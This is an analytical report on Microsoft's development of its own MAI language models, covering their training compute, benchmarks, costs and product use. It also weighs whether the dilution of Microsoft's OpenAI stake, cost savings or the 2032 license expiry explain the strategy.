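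Microsoft writes in its 2026 annual report, which must describe the main risks to its business, that its AI strategy depends partly on other companies that provide models and technology. Many of these partners compete with it, and some are also significant customers of Azure. The passage names no company, but OpenAI and Anthropic both fit all three descriptions.

Microsoft says in the report that a partner could change its strategy or its contract with Microsoft, or that Microsoft could lose access to the partner's technology. Any of these could make Microsoft's AI products less competitive. A partner could also buy less computing than Microsoft expects, or buy it later. Microsoft adds that it may change prices or how it divides scarce capacity, and that customers may respond by moving their work elsewhere.

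Microsoft names OpenAI in a separate passage on acquisitions and alliances. It warns there that it has "limited ability to control or influence" the companies with which it has such arrangements, and that an arrangement may end early or need renegotiation. Microsoft and OpenAI had already renegotiated their contract twice in the same fiscal year.

Risk factors are weak evidence of what a company's managers expect. Lawyers write them broadly, partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and don't give probabilities. They are more useful as evidence of how Microsoft believes it could be harmed. In the report, Microsoft warns that independence also carries risk, because developing its own AI models, chips and infrastructure could raise its costs and reduce its profit margins.

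## How far has Microsoft got in building its own frontier models?

By December 2026 Microsoft had trained a base model, the first stage of a language model, that was about as good as the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had better models by then, and Microsoft had not announced a finished general-purpose model built on its new base. Microsoft had got further with smaller, cheaper models for particular jobs, and several already run inside GitHub Copilot, Excel and PowerPoint.

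### From MAI-1-preview to the 2027 goal

In August 2025, Microsoft released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house. It said it trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but did not disclose the model's size or training data. At launch, the model ranked 13th for text on LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI still restricted its AGI work at the time, so the ranking may understate what its researchers could have done.

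Before MAI-1-preview, Microsoft made another MAI model by further training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)* (2026).

On November 6, 2025, nine days after that restriction ended, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Suleyman. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. Suleyman calls his version "humanist superintelligence", which he described at a conference in June as highly capable AI designed to serve people (transcript in Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). Microsoft reorganized in early 2026 and moved Suleyman, who had also been running its consumer Copilot, to model development.

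On April 2, 2026, Microsoft presented speech, voice and image models. It said the new transcription model was more accurate than rival products in 11 of the 25 languages tested. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026) quotes Suleyman on the larger goal, from an interview the same day: "Certainly by 2027, the objective is to really get to state-of-the-art". The goal covers models that respond to or generate text, images and audio. Suleyman also admitted that Microsoft could not yet train models at the largest scale.

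Bloomberg paraphrased the deadline as "by next year", which could mean as late as the end of 2027.

### What a frontier model requires

Developers build a language model in stages. In pre-training, they train the model on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to predict each token from those before it. The resulting base model contains a lot of information but is poor at following instructions or working through a long task. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts problems in areas such as mathematics and programming, and the training software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely.

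Both stages need enormous numbers of chips. Developers measure the computing used for training in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, which are single calculations. Suleyman said in June that the computing behind frontier models had grown a trillion-fold in 15 years, or a bit more than sixfold a year. He expected another thousandfold increase in the next few years. A company that catches up with the frontier will soon fall behind again if it trains its next model on the same number of chips, unless its methods improve very quickly.

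A developer also needs data. In distillation, a new model learns from the answers of an existing one. This is faster than learning from human writing alone, but Microsoft has rejected it for its main models. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026) argues that a distilled model remains tied to the design choices of the model it learned from and adapts badly to new situations.

Researchers matter partly because good methods reduce the number of chips needed. Researchers are also hard to replace with money alone, because a design that helps a small model often stops helping when the model gets bigger, and someone has to find out which designs still work.

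### MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft showed seven models at its Build conference on June 2, 2026. The Stack pointed out that five were updates to existing models. The important new one was MAI-Thinking-1, Microsoft's first reasoning model, meaning one that works through a problem in writing before it answers.

The model has about one trillion parameters but uses only about 35 billion of them for any one token, because half of its layers each contain 512 small networks called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token. This design, called a mixture of experts, lets a model store a lot of knowledge while limiting the computation needed for each token.

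Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report, gives unusually full details of the training. Pre-training ran on 8,192 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and covered 30 trillion tokens, followed by another 3.55 trillion with more science, mathematics and code. A common rule of thumb puts training computing at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × 34.7 billion × 33.55 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

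This leaves out the reinforcement learning, which ran for thousands of steps.

The training text came from the public web, GitHub code, books, academic papers, news and licensed sources. Microsoft says it used no text written by language models in pre-training and tried to remove such text from what it collected. The reinforcement learning also began without examples of other models' reasoning. One small component did come from OpenAI, the tokenizer that splits text into tokens, because Microsoft's tools already worked with it.

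Microsoft's results are good for a model of this size but not state of the art. The table gives percentages. Microsoft took its rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications, so the test conditions were not identical.

| Test | Subject | MAI-Thinking-1 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 97.0 | 95.6 | 99.8 | — |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 84.2 | 89.9 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
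| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing real software | 73.5 | 79.6 | 80.8 | — |
| SWE-Bench Pro | harder software tasks | 52.8 | — | 53.4 | 57.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line work | 46.0 | 59.1 | 65.4 | 75.1 |

Microsoft's launch page accurately describes the model as "toe-to-toe" with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, but Opus was 7 and 19 points ahead on the other two programming tests. Microsoft attributes the weak Terminal-Bench score to the lack of practice environments of that type in the model's training. The explanation is reasonable, but a customer who needs that kind of work done would still notice the difference.

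Microsoft also paid professional raters to compare answers to 1,276 everyday requests without knowing which model had written them. The raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Sonnet 4.6 in 49 percent of comparisons and Sonnet in 45 percent, a lead barely larger than the margin of error. The advantage came from style and brevity, not accuracy. Against Opus 4.6, MAI-Thinking-1 won 43 percent of comparisons and lost 52 percent.

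Microsoft also compared MAI-Thinking-1 with somewhat old rivals. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, according to Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026), and The Stack already named GPT-5.5, a newer model than the one in Microsoft's table, as a competitor. MAI-Thinking-1 was at first open only to selected customers and reached public preview on August 12. So by the time most customers could try the model, Microsoft was about half a year behind on its best programming result and further behind on the others.

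### MAI-Base-2

Microsoft took a much bigger step with its next base model, MAI-Base-2, which it announced on October 15, 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for each token. Pre-training took 38 days in August and September on 16,000 GB200 chips, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*.

The number of chips and the training time imply roughly 3 to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs of computing, around five or six times the figure for the previous base model, MAI-Base-1. This assumes that each GB200 chip ran at a quarter to a third of its maximum speed, as large training runs often do. That maximum is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The true number could be higher, because Microsoft did part of the earlier training at 8-bit precision, which is faster, and may have done so again.

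| Model | Date | Parameters (active / total) | Chips | Training tokens | Estimated computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-1-preview | August 2025 | not disclosed | about 15,000 H100 | not disclosed | — |
| MAI-Base-1, the base of MAI-Thinking-1 | June 2026 | 35 billion / 1 trillion | 8,192 GB200 | 33.55 trillion | 7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs |
| MAI-Base-2 | October 2026 | 80 billion / 2.8 trillion | 16,000 GB200 | — | 3–4 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |

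Better methods may have contributed more than the extra chips. Microsoft reports that MAI-Base-1 takes 6.3 to 12.7 times as much computing as MAI-Base-2 to reach the same quality. If that is right, Microsoft would have needed at least 30 times the computing it used for MAI-Base-1 to match MAI-Base-2 with its old methods.

When Microsoft designed MAI-Base-1, it tried putting experts in every layer but settled on every second layer. The two designs needed about the same amount of arithmetic for the same quality, but the chips took longer to do it with experts in every layer. For MAI-Base-2, Microsoft's engineers reorganized the memory and spread the work more evenly among the experts. This raised the expert layers' use of the chips' capacity from 24 percent to 35 percent, which made it practical to have experts in every layer.

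MAI-Base-1 came slightly behind DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger Chinese model, on Microsoft's tests of how well base models predict unfamiliar text. MAI-Base-2 beat DeepSeek-V4-Pro and every other open-weight model Microsoft tried. Microsoft calculated that DeepSeek's model needs 4.2 to 12.3 times as much computing for similar results. Some reports mention only the top of that range, a factor of twelve.

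### Is MAI-Base-2 as good as OpenAI's models?

Suleyman told staff on October 15 that Microsoft's new base model, MAI-Base-2, outperformed the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the compute (凤凰网, *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一*, 2026, citing Business Insider). He said Microsoft had made the comparison privately, using technical information it has about OpenAI's models, so outsiders cannot repeat it.

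Five weeks later he was more modest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed on November 22 that frontier labs publish a common measure of their base models and agree on limits they would not pass until safety monitoring caught up. The measure was log-perplexity, the average surprise a model shows at each next token, so lower is better. Suleyman replied that Microsoft's model, which he called MAI-2 Base, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's own test text, "in the same ballpark" as the base of GPT-5.6 Sol. Faisal (2026), in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*, sets this beside OpenAI's figures:

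| Model | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 |
| OpenAI's newest models | below 0.8 |

The two statements don't necessarily conflict, since Microsoft's test text differs from OpenAI's. A developer that uses its own tests to make hundreds of design decisions will tend to do slightly better on those tests than on others. The November figure is therefore safer to rely on. If Microsoft had clearly won on OpenAI's text, Suleyman would presumably have mentioned it.

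OpenAI's newest models are at least 0.019 better than Microsoft's. That is about a quarter of the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and it probably took more work, because each improvement tends to require more computing than the last.

The remark about a quarter of the computing supports Microsoft's claim to efficiency, but it also supports Suleyman's admission in April. OpenAI had put roughly four times as much computing into a model that was already on sale in July. Labs tend to find the same improvements, and if OpenAI adopts similar methods, its larger supply of chips will give it the better model.

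A good base model still has to go through reinforcement learning, where MAI-Thinking-1 lost ground to its competitors on long programming tasks. In mid-November, MAI-Thinking-1 was still the general reasoning model Microsoft offered. A finished model built on MAI-Base-2 will be the first real test of the text part of the 2027 goal.

Microsoft is probably closer to the frontier in speech and images. On its website in October, Microsoft AI (2026) advertised leading accuracy for its second transcription model on FLEURS, a multilingual speech test, and in the rankings of the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It called its image model's scores "best-in-class" for a lower price, which is a weaker claim than being the best. These models are much cheaper to train than a frontier language model, so a shortage of chips matters less.

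### Chips, data and researchers

Microsoft does not publish a separate budget for the MAI models, but the final training run of MAI-Base-2 was almost certainly a small part of their cost. The run took about 14.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $44 million to $73 million at an assumed rental price of $3 to $5 per chip-hour. Microsoft's capital expenditures from April to June 2026 were more than 500 times the higher figure.

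The full cost must be much larger, because it also includes preliminary tests, reinforcement learning, failed experiments and the computing needed to serve customers. Before the main run of MAI-Base-1, researchers tested their ideas on a "ladder" of smaller models, the smallest with 365 million active parameters, and adopted a change only if it kept working in the larger models.

Because Microsoft is so profitable, its main constraint is spare chips rather than money. Azure is short of capacity, so Microsoft cannot rent the chips that Suleyman's researchers use to customers, including OpenAI. Microsoft doubled the training cluster from about 8,000 to 16,000 chips between the two base models, which suggests that it was willing to give up some of that income.

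Microsoft's own chips may relieve the shortage a bit. Its engineers have run MAI-Thinking-1 on Maia 200, a Microsoft AI chip, to answer requests, but both of the large training runs used Nvidia's chips.

Even less is known about spending on data. Microsoft says it licensed or acquired part of its training text, but doesn't name prices. Its decision to avoid distillation and machine-written text probably makes the data more expensive, because people have to write more of it, but it also lets Microsoft tell business customers where the data came from. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* gives July 2025 as the cut-off date for the training data, almost a year before the model's release.

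Microsoft's best-known spending on researchers came in March 2024, when it hired Suleyman and most of the staff of his start-up, Inflection AI, and agreed to pay Inflection a reported $650 million, mainly to license its technology. More recently it has recruited from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. The institute's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, was leading the superintelligence team by August 2026. That month he told Foley (2026), in *Microsoft 2.5*, that self-sufficiency was a long-term mission, which sounds less urgent than Suleyman's deadline.

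### The cheaper models of November 2026

Microsoft announced another seven models at its Ignite conference on November 17. They include models for programming, cybersecurity, images, live speech and decisions, according to gen-ai.news' *Microsoft launches seven MAI models at Ignite 2026* (2026). Microsoft advertised them mostly on price. Smith (2026), in *At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models*, reads the launch as a bet that programming teams need affordable models for specific tasks more than frontier performance on every job.

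The main example of Microsoft's progress is MAI Code 2. In *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026), Microsoft AI says the model achieves 98 percent of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality for about 40 percent of the price, and 96 percent of Claude Opus 5.5's for 5 percent of the price. Quality is averaged over four programming benchmarks: DeepSWE 1.1, Terminal Bench 2.1, SWE-Atlas and FrontierCode v1.1.

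At full price, Microsoft's MAI Code 2 is much cheaper per task than Opus 5.5 but only modestly cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. 吴 (2026), in *微软编程 AI 模型*, gives the average cost per task as $0.309 for MAI Code 2, $0.761 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $6.306 for Opus 5.5. But Microsoft's figure includes a temporary 50 percent discount, as TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) notes. Without the discount, a task would cost about $0.62, which is 81 percent of the price of GPT-6.1 Sol and 10 percent of the price of Opus 5.5.

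The discount matters even more for the smaller version, MAI Code 2 Flash. It passed 61.0 percent of tasks on three of these benchmarks, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 55.1 percent and Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 at 53.9 percent. With the discount, Flash costs $0.052 a task, 65 percent as much as Luna, so Luna must cost about $0.08. Without the discount, Flash would cost about $0.10, more than Luna.

The quality results suggest fast progress. In June, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 92 percent as high as GPT-5.4 on SWE-Bench Pro but only 61 percent as high on Terminal-Bench 2.0. By November, Microsoft's coding model was almost level with a newer OpenAI model across four tests. However, the June and November benchmarks were not the same. Neither GPT-6.1 Sol nor Opus 5.5 was the strongest model on sale, so the gap to the frontier was also larger than 2 or 4 percent.

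Microsoft says the coding models are not yet tuned for fundamental scientific research or for agents that work on their own for very long periods. Frontier labs compete hardest on those tasks.

Cybersecurity is the only field in which Microsoft claims an outright win over one of OpenAI's larger models. It says MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra on CyberGymE2E, a security benchmark, at less than 2 percent of the cost per task. A specialized model can beat a much larger general model in its specialty, so this result is weak evidence of how Microsoft's models would compare overall.

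### Which products already use MAI models?

Microsoft has brought its MAI models to customers mainly through products that previously relied on OpenAI or Anthropic. Stan (2026) reported in July, in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, that Microsoft was sending requests from some app features to its own models instead of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

| Product | MAI model | Announced |
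|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash, later MAI Code 2 and Code 2 Flash | June and November 2026 |
| PowerPoint | MAI-Image-2.5 | June 2026 |
| Excel | a specialized version of MAI-Code-1-Flash | July 2026 |
| Microsoft 365 products and the data service Fabric IQ | MAI Work Flash | November 2026 |

Most of these models are small. MAI-Code-1-Flash has 5 billion active parameters, and Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* compares it with Anthropic's small model, Haiku, rather than a frontier model. Microsoft first trained it inside GitHub Copilot's software, with the same tools it would use once deployed. Microsoft then used the result as the starting point for the Excel model, as Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) explains. This is how the Excel model, though far below the frontier, could match GPT-5.6 on the most common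 spreadsheet tasks.

Microsoft repeated the approach in November by adapting MAI Code 2 Flash into MAI Work Flash, a single model for office products, according to TrustList's *MAI Code 2 Flash* (2026).

In GitHub Copilot, MAI Code 2 is available on eligible paid plans, while students and people on the free plan can use Flash. Those users bring in little or no subscription revenue, so Microsoft has a particularly strong reason to give them a model it can run cheaply.

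## Is the shrinking stake a reason for Microsoft to build its own models?

The shrinking stake is at most a minor reason. Microsoft says it decided in early 2025 to build frontier models, before it owned a percentage of OpenAI that new investors could dilute. A smaller stake does make it slightly cheaper for Microsoft to take customers from OpenAI, probably by a dollar or two for every $100 of sales. The cost of running large models, the price Microsoft pays Anthropic and the end of its OpenAI license in 2032 are stronger reasons.

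### The reasons Microsoft's leaders have given

In April 2025 Suleyman argued against building the most advanced models. He told CNBC that it was cheaper to stay three to six months behind whoever was ahead, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft AI Chief Sees Advantage in Building Models*. He called this approach "off-frontier" and said Microsoft wanted to be "a very tight second". He said that building the world's best model first would be very expensive and would duplicate OpenAI's work.

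By November he was describing a different aim. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, quote him as saying that Microsoft had been working on a "self-sufficiency effort" for about a year. He called the old contract's cap on model size "a big limitation" for a company as large as Microsoft. He said self-sufficiency meant training frontier models of all sizes on Microsoft's own data and computing power, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*.

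In February 2026 Suleyman told the *Financial Times* that he wanted "true self-sufficiency". According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties*, this meant control of everything from training data to the software customers use at work.

His statements in early April are hard to reconcile. In the April 2 interview that Bloomberg Law published, he set the 2027 goal and said, "We must deliver the absolute frontier." A day later, *Microsoft doesn't mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted him as seeing "an enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier". Both can be true only if he counts a model a few months behind the best as state of the art.

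In June he said the contract explained the timing. Microsoft had been "set free from our contract with OpenAI" only about six months earlier, he told VentureBeat in an interview that *Microsoft AI chief says company was “set free” from OpenAI* (2026) reproduces. He explained the motive the same month in Decoder's podcast interview *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*. He expected superintelligence to become the most valuable technology of all time, and said Microsoft could not remain "structurally dependent on a third party" for it.

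Nadella has worried about dependence for longer. His email about IBM dates from April 2022, before ChatGPT existed. In court in May 2026, he said Microsoft had been outsourcing much of its core development and "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI", GeekWire reported. He therefore wanted Microsoft to have access to what OpenAI produced and to keep building its own knowledge. Vocolife's *Microsoft Feared OpenAI Dependency*, a summary of CNBC's trial coverage, adds that he wanted "real agency at every layer of the stack". The email is better evidence than the testimony because he wrote it years before anyone sued.

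On October 29, 2025, the day after the recapitalization, Nadella told analysts that Microsoft had to fund its own research and models because they would set it apart in the long run. He was explaining why Microsoft turned down some cloud business that was too concentrated, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*.

Neither man gave the size of the stake as a reason in any of these statements. That is weak evidence that it played no part, since saying publicly that Microsoft now had less reason to protect OpenAI could reduce the value of an investment worth nearly $200 billion. 凤凰网 made a similar point when Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 beat OpenAI's model. If such a remark lowered OpenAI's $852 billion valuation by 1 percent, Microsoft would lose about $2 billion on paper.

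### The decision came before the dilution

Suleyman told Decoder in June 2026 that Microsoft decided to build its own models "in the early part of last year" and that the decision then shaped the contract negotiations. The new contract followed in October 2025. Microsoft announced the superintelligence team in November, almost four months before OpenAI announced the first $110 billion of the funding round. Suleyman set the team's 2027 goal two days after the round closed, but the team already existed by then.

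People often date their decisions too early in hindsight, and this account fits badly with the "very tight second" interview of April 2025. However, a March 2025 report supports it. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft had created in-house models it believed could rival OpenAI's, and had tested how models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI would work in Copilot. The contract did not yet allow Suleyman to build anything larger, so he may have been presenting that limit as a choice in the interview.

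He was less clear about what started the change. He told Decoder that the OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 had triggered it, then said a few minutes later that it had begun well before that. Both accounts put the start more than two years before the funding round.

It seems unlikely that Microsoft began building its own models because it expected dilution. It knew that OpenAI would need more money, but in early 2025 it still held a capped claim on profits. New investors could delay that claim but not reduce it, and nobody knew what percentage stake Microsoft would receive in exchange for it.

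Building its own models also would not restore any of the percentage Microsoft lost to dilution. Buying about $33 billion of new shares would have kept the stake at 27 percent, but Microsoft apparently bought few or none. Microsoft did not need new models to replace lost access either, because its OpenAI license would be the same with a 10 percent stake.

If dilution were pushing Microsoft toward the frontier, its public goals should also have become more ambitious as its stake shrank, but if anything they became more modest. On the October 2026 earnings call, Microsoft said its MAI models should come within three to six months of the leading models at a fraction of the training cost, according to AlphaSense. Suleyman had described the same gap in April 2025.

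### How the round may still have mattered

The funding round could have led Microsoft to speed up an existing plan or spend more on it. A smaller share of OpenAI's profits gives Microsoft more reason to earn money from AI in other ways, but that reason is fairly weak if the new investment also increases those profits.

OpenAI's new owners probably give Microsoft more reason to build its own models than its smaller stake does. Amazon runs a rival cloud, and Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's API two months after Amazon announced its investment and accompanying distribution deal. Microsoft could no longer count on OpenAI's models to bring customers to Azure, so a model it controlled became more valuable.

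Amazon's commercial deal caused this damage, though. Azure would face the same competition today if Amazon had signed the deal without buying any shares, and the share purchase alone would have changed little for Azure.

Microsoft also has less influence over a supplier that increasingly competes with it. Microsoft added OpenAI to its list of competitors in July 2024, according to Slashdot. Suleyman told Decoder that OpenAI had expanded from research into consumer products, business subscriptions, data centers and its own chip. Microsoft once had strong influence over OpenAI because it supplied almost all of OpenAI's capital. Now that OpenAI has raised $122 billion, mostly from other investors, it needs Microsoft's money much less.

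The round reduced Microsoft's influence over OpenAI, but keeping its 27 percent stake would not have prevented this. Microsoft would still have no board seat, and OpenAI would still have other investors to turn to.

OpenAI announced Amazon's investment five weeks before Suleyman named 2027 as his goal, so the news could have influenced the deadline or the budget. But in June he said Microsoft had no pressing need to fill gaps within three or six months, because it could already offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, according to The Executive Brief's *Mustafa Suleyman says Microsoft was “set free” from OpenAI six months ago*. Microsoft's internal budgets might show whether the investment affected its plans, but they are not public.

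### What Microsoft loses when it takes a sale from OpenAI

Microsoft competes with OpenAI but also owns part of it, so each customer it wins from OpenAI reduces the value of its own stake. Microsoft loses less this way when its stake is smaller. This is the most direct way in which dilution could encourage Microsoft to build its own models.

Suppose a customer moves $100 of spending from OpenAI to Microsoft's own models, and OpenAI would have kept $30 of it as profit. The $30 is an assumption, and a generous one for a company that is losing billions of dollars a quarter. Microsoft's lost claim on that profit depends on its stake:

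27% × $30 = $8.10

25% × $30 = $7.50

23.1% × $30 = $6.93

The full round therefore saves Microsoft $1.17 for every $100 it takes from OpenAI. If OpenAI's profit on that $100 were only $10, the saving would be 39 cents, and if OpenAI made no profit, there would be no saving.

Microsoft would also lose its revenue share, which is $20 at the reported rate of 20 percent, and it could lose cloud sales. Assume also that OpenAI would have spent $30 of the $100 on Azure and that Microsoft would have kept a third of that, or $10, as profit. The last $20 of the customer's money would have gone to OpenAI's other costs.

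| Microsoft's loss per $100 of sales | 27% stake | 25% stake | 23.1% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim on OpenAI's profit | $8.10 | $7.50 | $6.93 |
| Revenue share | $20.00 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| Profit on Azure sales | $10.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |
| **Total** | **$38.10** | **$37.50** | **$36.93** |

Microsoft gains only if its profit on the $100 exceeds this total. It needed a profit margin above 38.1 percent before the round and needs one above 36.9 percent after it. Dilution would change the decision only for a product with a margin between those two figures.

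The revenue share and Azure rows may overstate the loss. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stop at $38 billion. If OpenAI will reach that limit anyway, a lost sale only delays the $20 payment. OpenAI then bears that $20 loss itself, so its lost profit rises from $30 to $50, and Microsoft's share of that is $13.50 at 27 percent or $11.55 at 23.1 percent. Azure may lose little for now, because OpenAI has already committed to large purchases and other customers are waiting for capacity. Even if both are true, dilution reduces Microsoft's loss by only $1.95.

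The stake is irrelevant when Microsoft replaces OpenAI's models in its own products. Since April 2026 Microsoft has paid OpenAI no share of its sales, so OpenAI loses no direct revenue when Copilot switches from one of its models to an MAI model. Most replacements so far have been in Microsoft's own products, such as Excel, PowerPoint and GitHub Copilot. The example applies to customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI.

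If the MAI models were a great success and took $10 billion a year of sales from OpenAI, the saving of $1.17 per $100 of sales would add up to $117 million a year. At the rental prices assumed earlier, that would pay for about two training runs like the one for MAI-Base-2. It is too small to explain a change in strategy at Microsoft, which said on its April 2026 earnings call that it expected capital expenditures of roughly $190 billion in 2026.

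### Lower costs and a license that ends

Cost is a better explanation than the shrinking stake, though the savings differ between OpenAI's models and Anthropic's. Nadella said on the April call that Microsoft has a frontier model from OpenAI "royalty free" until 2032 and that "we fully plan to exploit it". Replacing that model with a small one of its own therefore saves Microsoft chips rather than a license fee, because a small model needs much less computing for each request.

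The savings can be large. On the same call, Nadella said Microsoft's transcription model had increased chip efficiency by 67 percent in early results, which means the same work needs about 40 percent fewer chips. *MSFT Q4'26 Conference Call Notes* (Earnings Call Intelligence, 2026) reports that MAI models reduced chip costs by 89 percent in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's software for sales, finance and customer service. Because Azure is short of capacity, Microsoft can rent the freed chips to customers.

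Microsoft would save cash by replacing Anthropic's models with its own. Suleyman told Bloomberg in June that Microsoft was paying Anthropic a lot and wanted to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost", according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays*. He said many people at Microsoft were each spending millions of dollars on AI usage. This is the motive he stated most bluntly, and it is unrelated to Microsoft's stake in OpenAI.

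SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported in July that Microsoft was moving tens of thousands of prompts in programs such as Excel and Outlook to its own MAI models because of the cost of its partners' best models. These prompts were only a small fraction of the total, so Microsoft was still far from relying mainly on its own models.

Cost per request explains the small MAI models well, but it is a weaker explanation for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than simple tasks like filling in a spreadsheet require. The end of the license in 2032 better explains a project of that size. When he announced the superintelligence team, Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that it would take several years before Microsoft was fully on the path to self-sufficiency. If Microsoft waited until 2031 to start, it might have nothing ready when its rights to new OpenAI models ended.

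The companies could renew the license, and Hood said in March 2025 that both were planning for the next one or two decades, Fortune reported. But Microsoft would negotiate from a weak position without an alternative. A good model of its own could pay for itself by lowering the price of a renewal, even if few customers used it. Likewise, Microsoft can challenge Anthropic's price more easily if it can move work elsewhere.

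OpenAI might also run out of money or fall behind. Microsoft could keep running the OpenAI models it already had, but they would soon be out of date, and its stake would lose value. In-house models would protect Copilot, but they would not replace OpenAI's payments to Microsoft for cloud computing. The Next Web (2026) calls Microsoft's combination of the OpenAI stake, Claude and its own models a "three-way hedge".

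Microsoft has less to lose from OpenAI's failure with 23 percent of the company than with 27 percent, so it has slightly less reason to build its own models as insurance. But the smaller stake also makes competing with OpenAI slightly more attractive, so it is not obvious whether dilution strengthens or weakens Microsoft's overall incentive to build them.

In a post that The State of AI discussed in July, Nadella wrote that a product's test results should keep improving even if Microsoft removes any one model from it. This rule for engineers responds to the concern about relying on a single supplier. It applies to Anthropic's models as much as to OpenAI's, and it would make sense even if Microsoft owned no part of either company.

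### Is it a waste to build what Microsoft can license or buy?

In 2025, Suleyman made a good case against Microsoft building its own models when he said it would duplicate OpenAI's work. Part of that case is now stronger, because Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI for selling OpenAI's models. Because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, its shareholders also bear part of the cost of OpenAI's research, in addition to all of the cost of Microsoft's own.

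*Microsoft has bad news for a key AI partner*, an analysis from the financial site TheStreet published in the Miami Herald, warns that Microsoft could end up paying to build "intelligence it could have kept renting at a known price". Microsoft's shares fell about 4 percent on June 2, the day it presented MAI-Thinking-1. The drop is weak evidence that investors objected to the models, since traders were taking profits and Anthropic had just filed to go public.

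Analysts disagreed widely about Microsoft's shares. The investment bank Stifel, worried about heavy spending, had a price target of about $415, while Thill at Jefferies had one of $675. Their disagreement covers all of Microsoft's AI spending, most of which goes to data centers and chips that the company would need even if it only ran other companies' models.

Another objection is that Microsoft can make money whichever developer has the best model. ProMarket notes that a customer who chooses any model in Foundry still uses Microsoft's tools, billing and cloud. But it also says Microsoft has reason to compete in models when using its own models reduces what it pays outside providers.

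Buying more from Anthropic would still leave Microsoft dependent on another company. The Stack interprets MAI-Thinking-1 as a declaration that Microsoft will not replace a difficult dependency on OpenAI with a similar one on Anthropic. Microsoft has no known long-term license to Claude, so Anthropic could raise its prices or withdraw a model. The Miami Herald article adds that suppliers with public shareholders will want to use their pricing power. Anthropic has gone public since that article was published.

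Suleyman also told Decoder that Microsoft can design its models and chips together. He said Microsoft's Maia 200 chip costs 30 percent less than Nvidia's GB200, and that MAI-Thinking-1 gets 1.4 times the performance per watt when Microsoft adapts it to the chip. Microsoft could do some of this with OpenAI's models, since it has their weights and code, but it has much less say over how OpenAI designs its next model.

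Much of the disagreement is about how much more customers will pay for the newest models than for ones a few months older. If a slightly older model is good enough for most work, Microsoft can follow the leaders cheaply and save a great deal. In June Suleyman told Semafor that Microsoft was level with "what was state of the art just a few months ago". By then Anthropic had released two models more advanced than the one Microsoft compared itself with, and programmers in particular tend to want the newest. As long as they do, Microsoft will have to keep paying Anthropic for the most demanding work while also paying to develop its own models.
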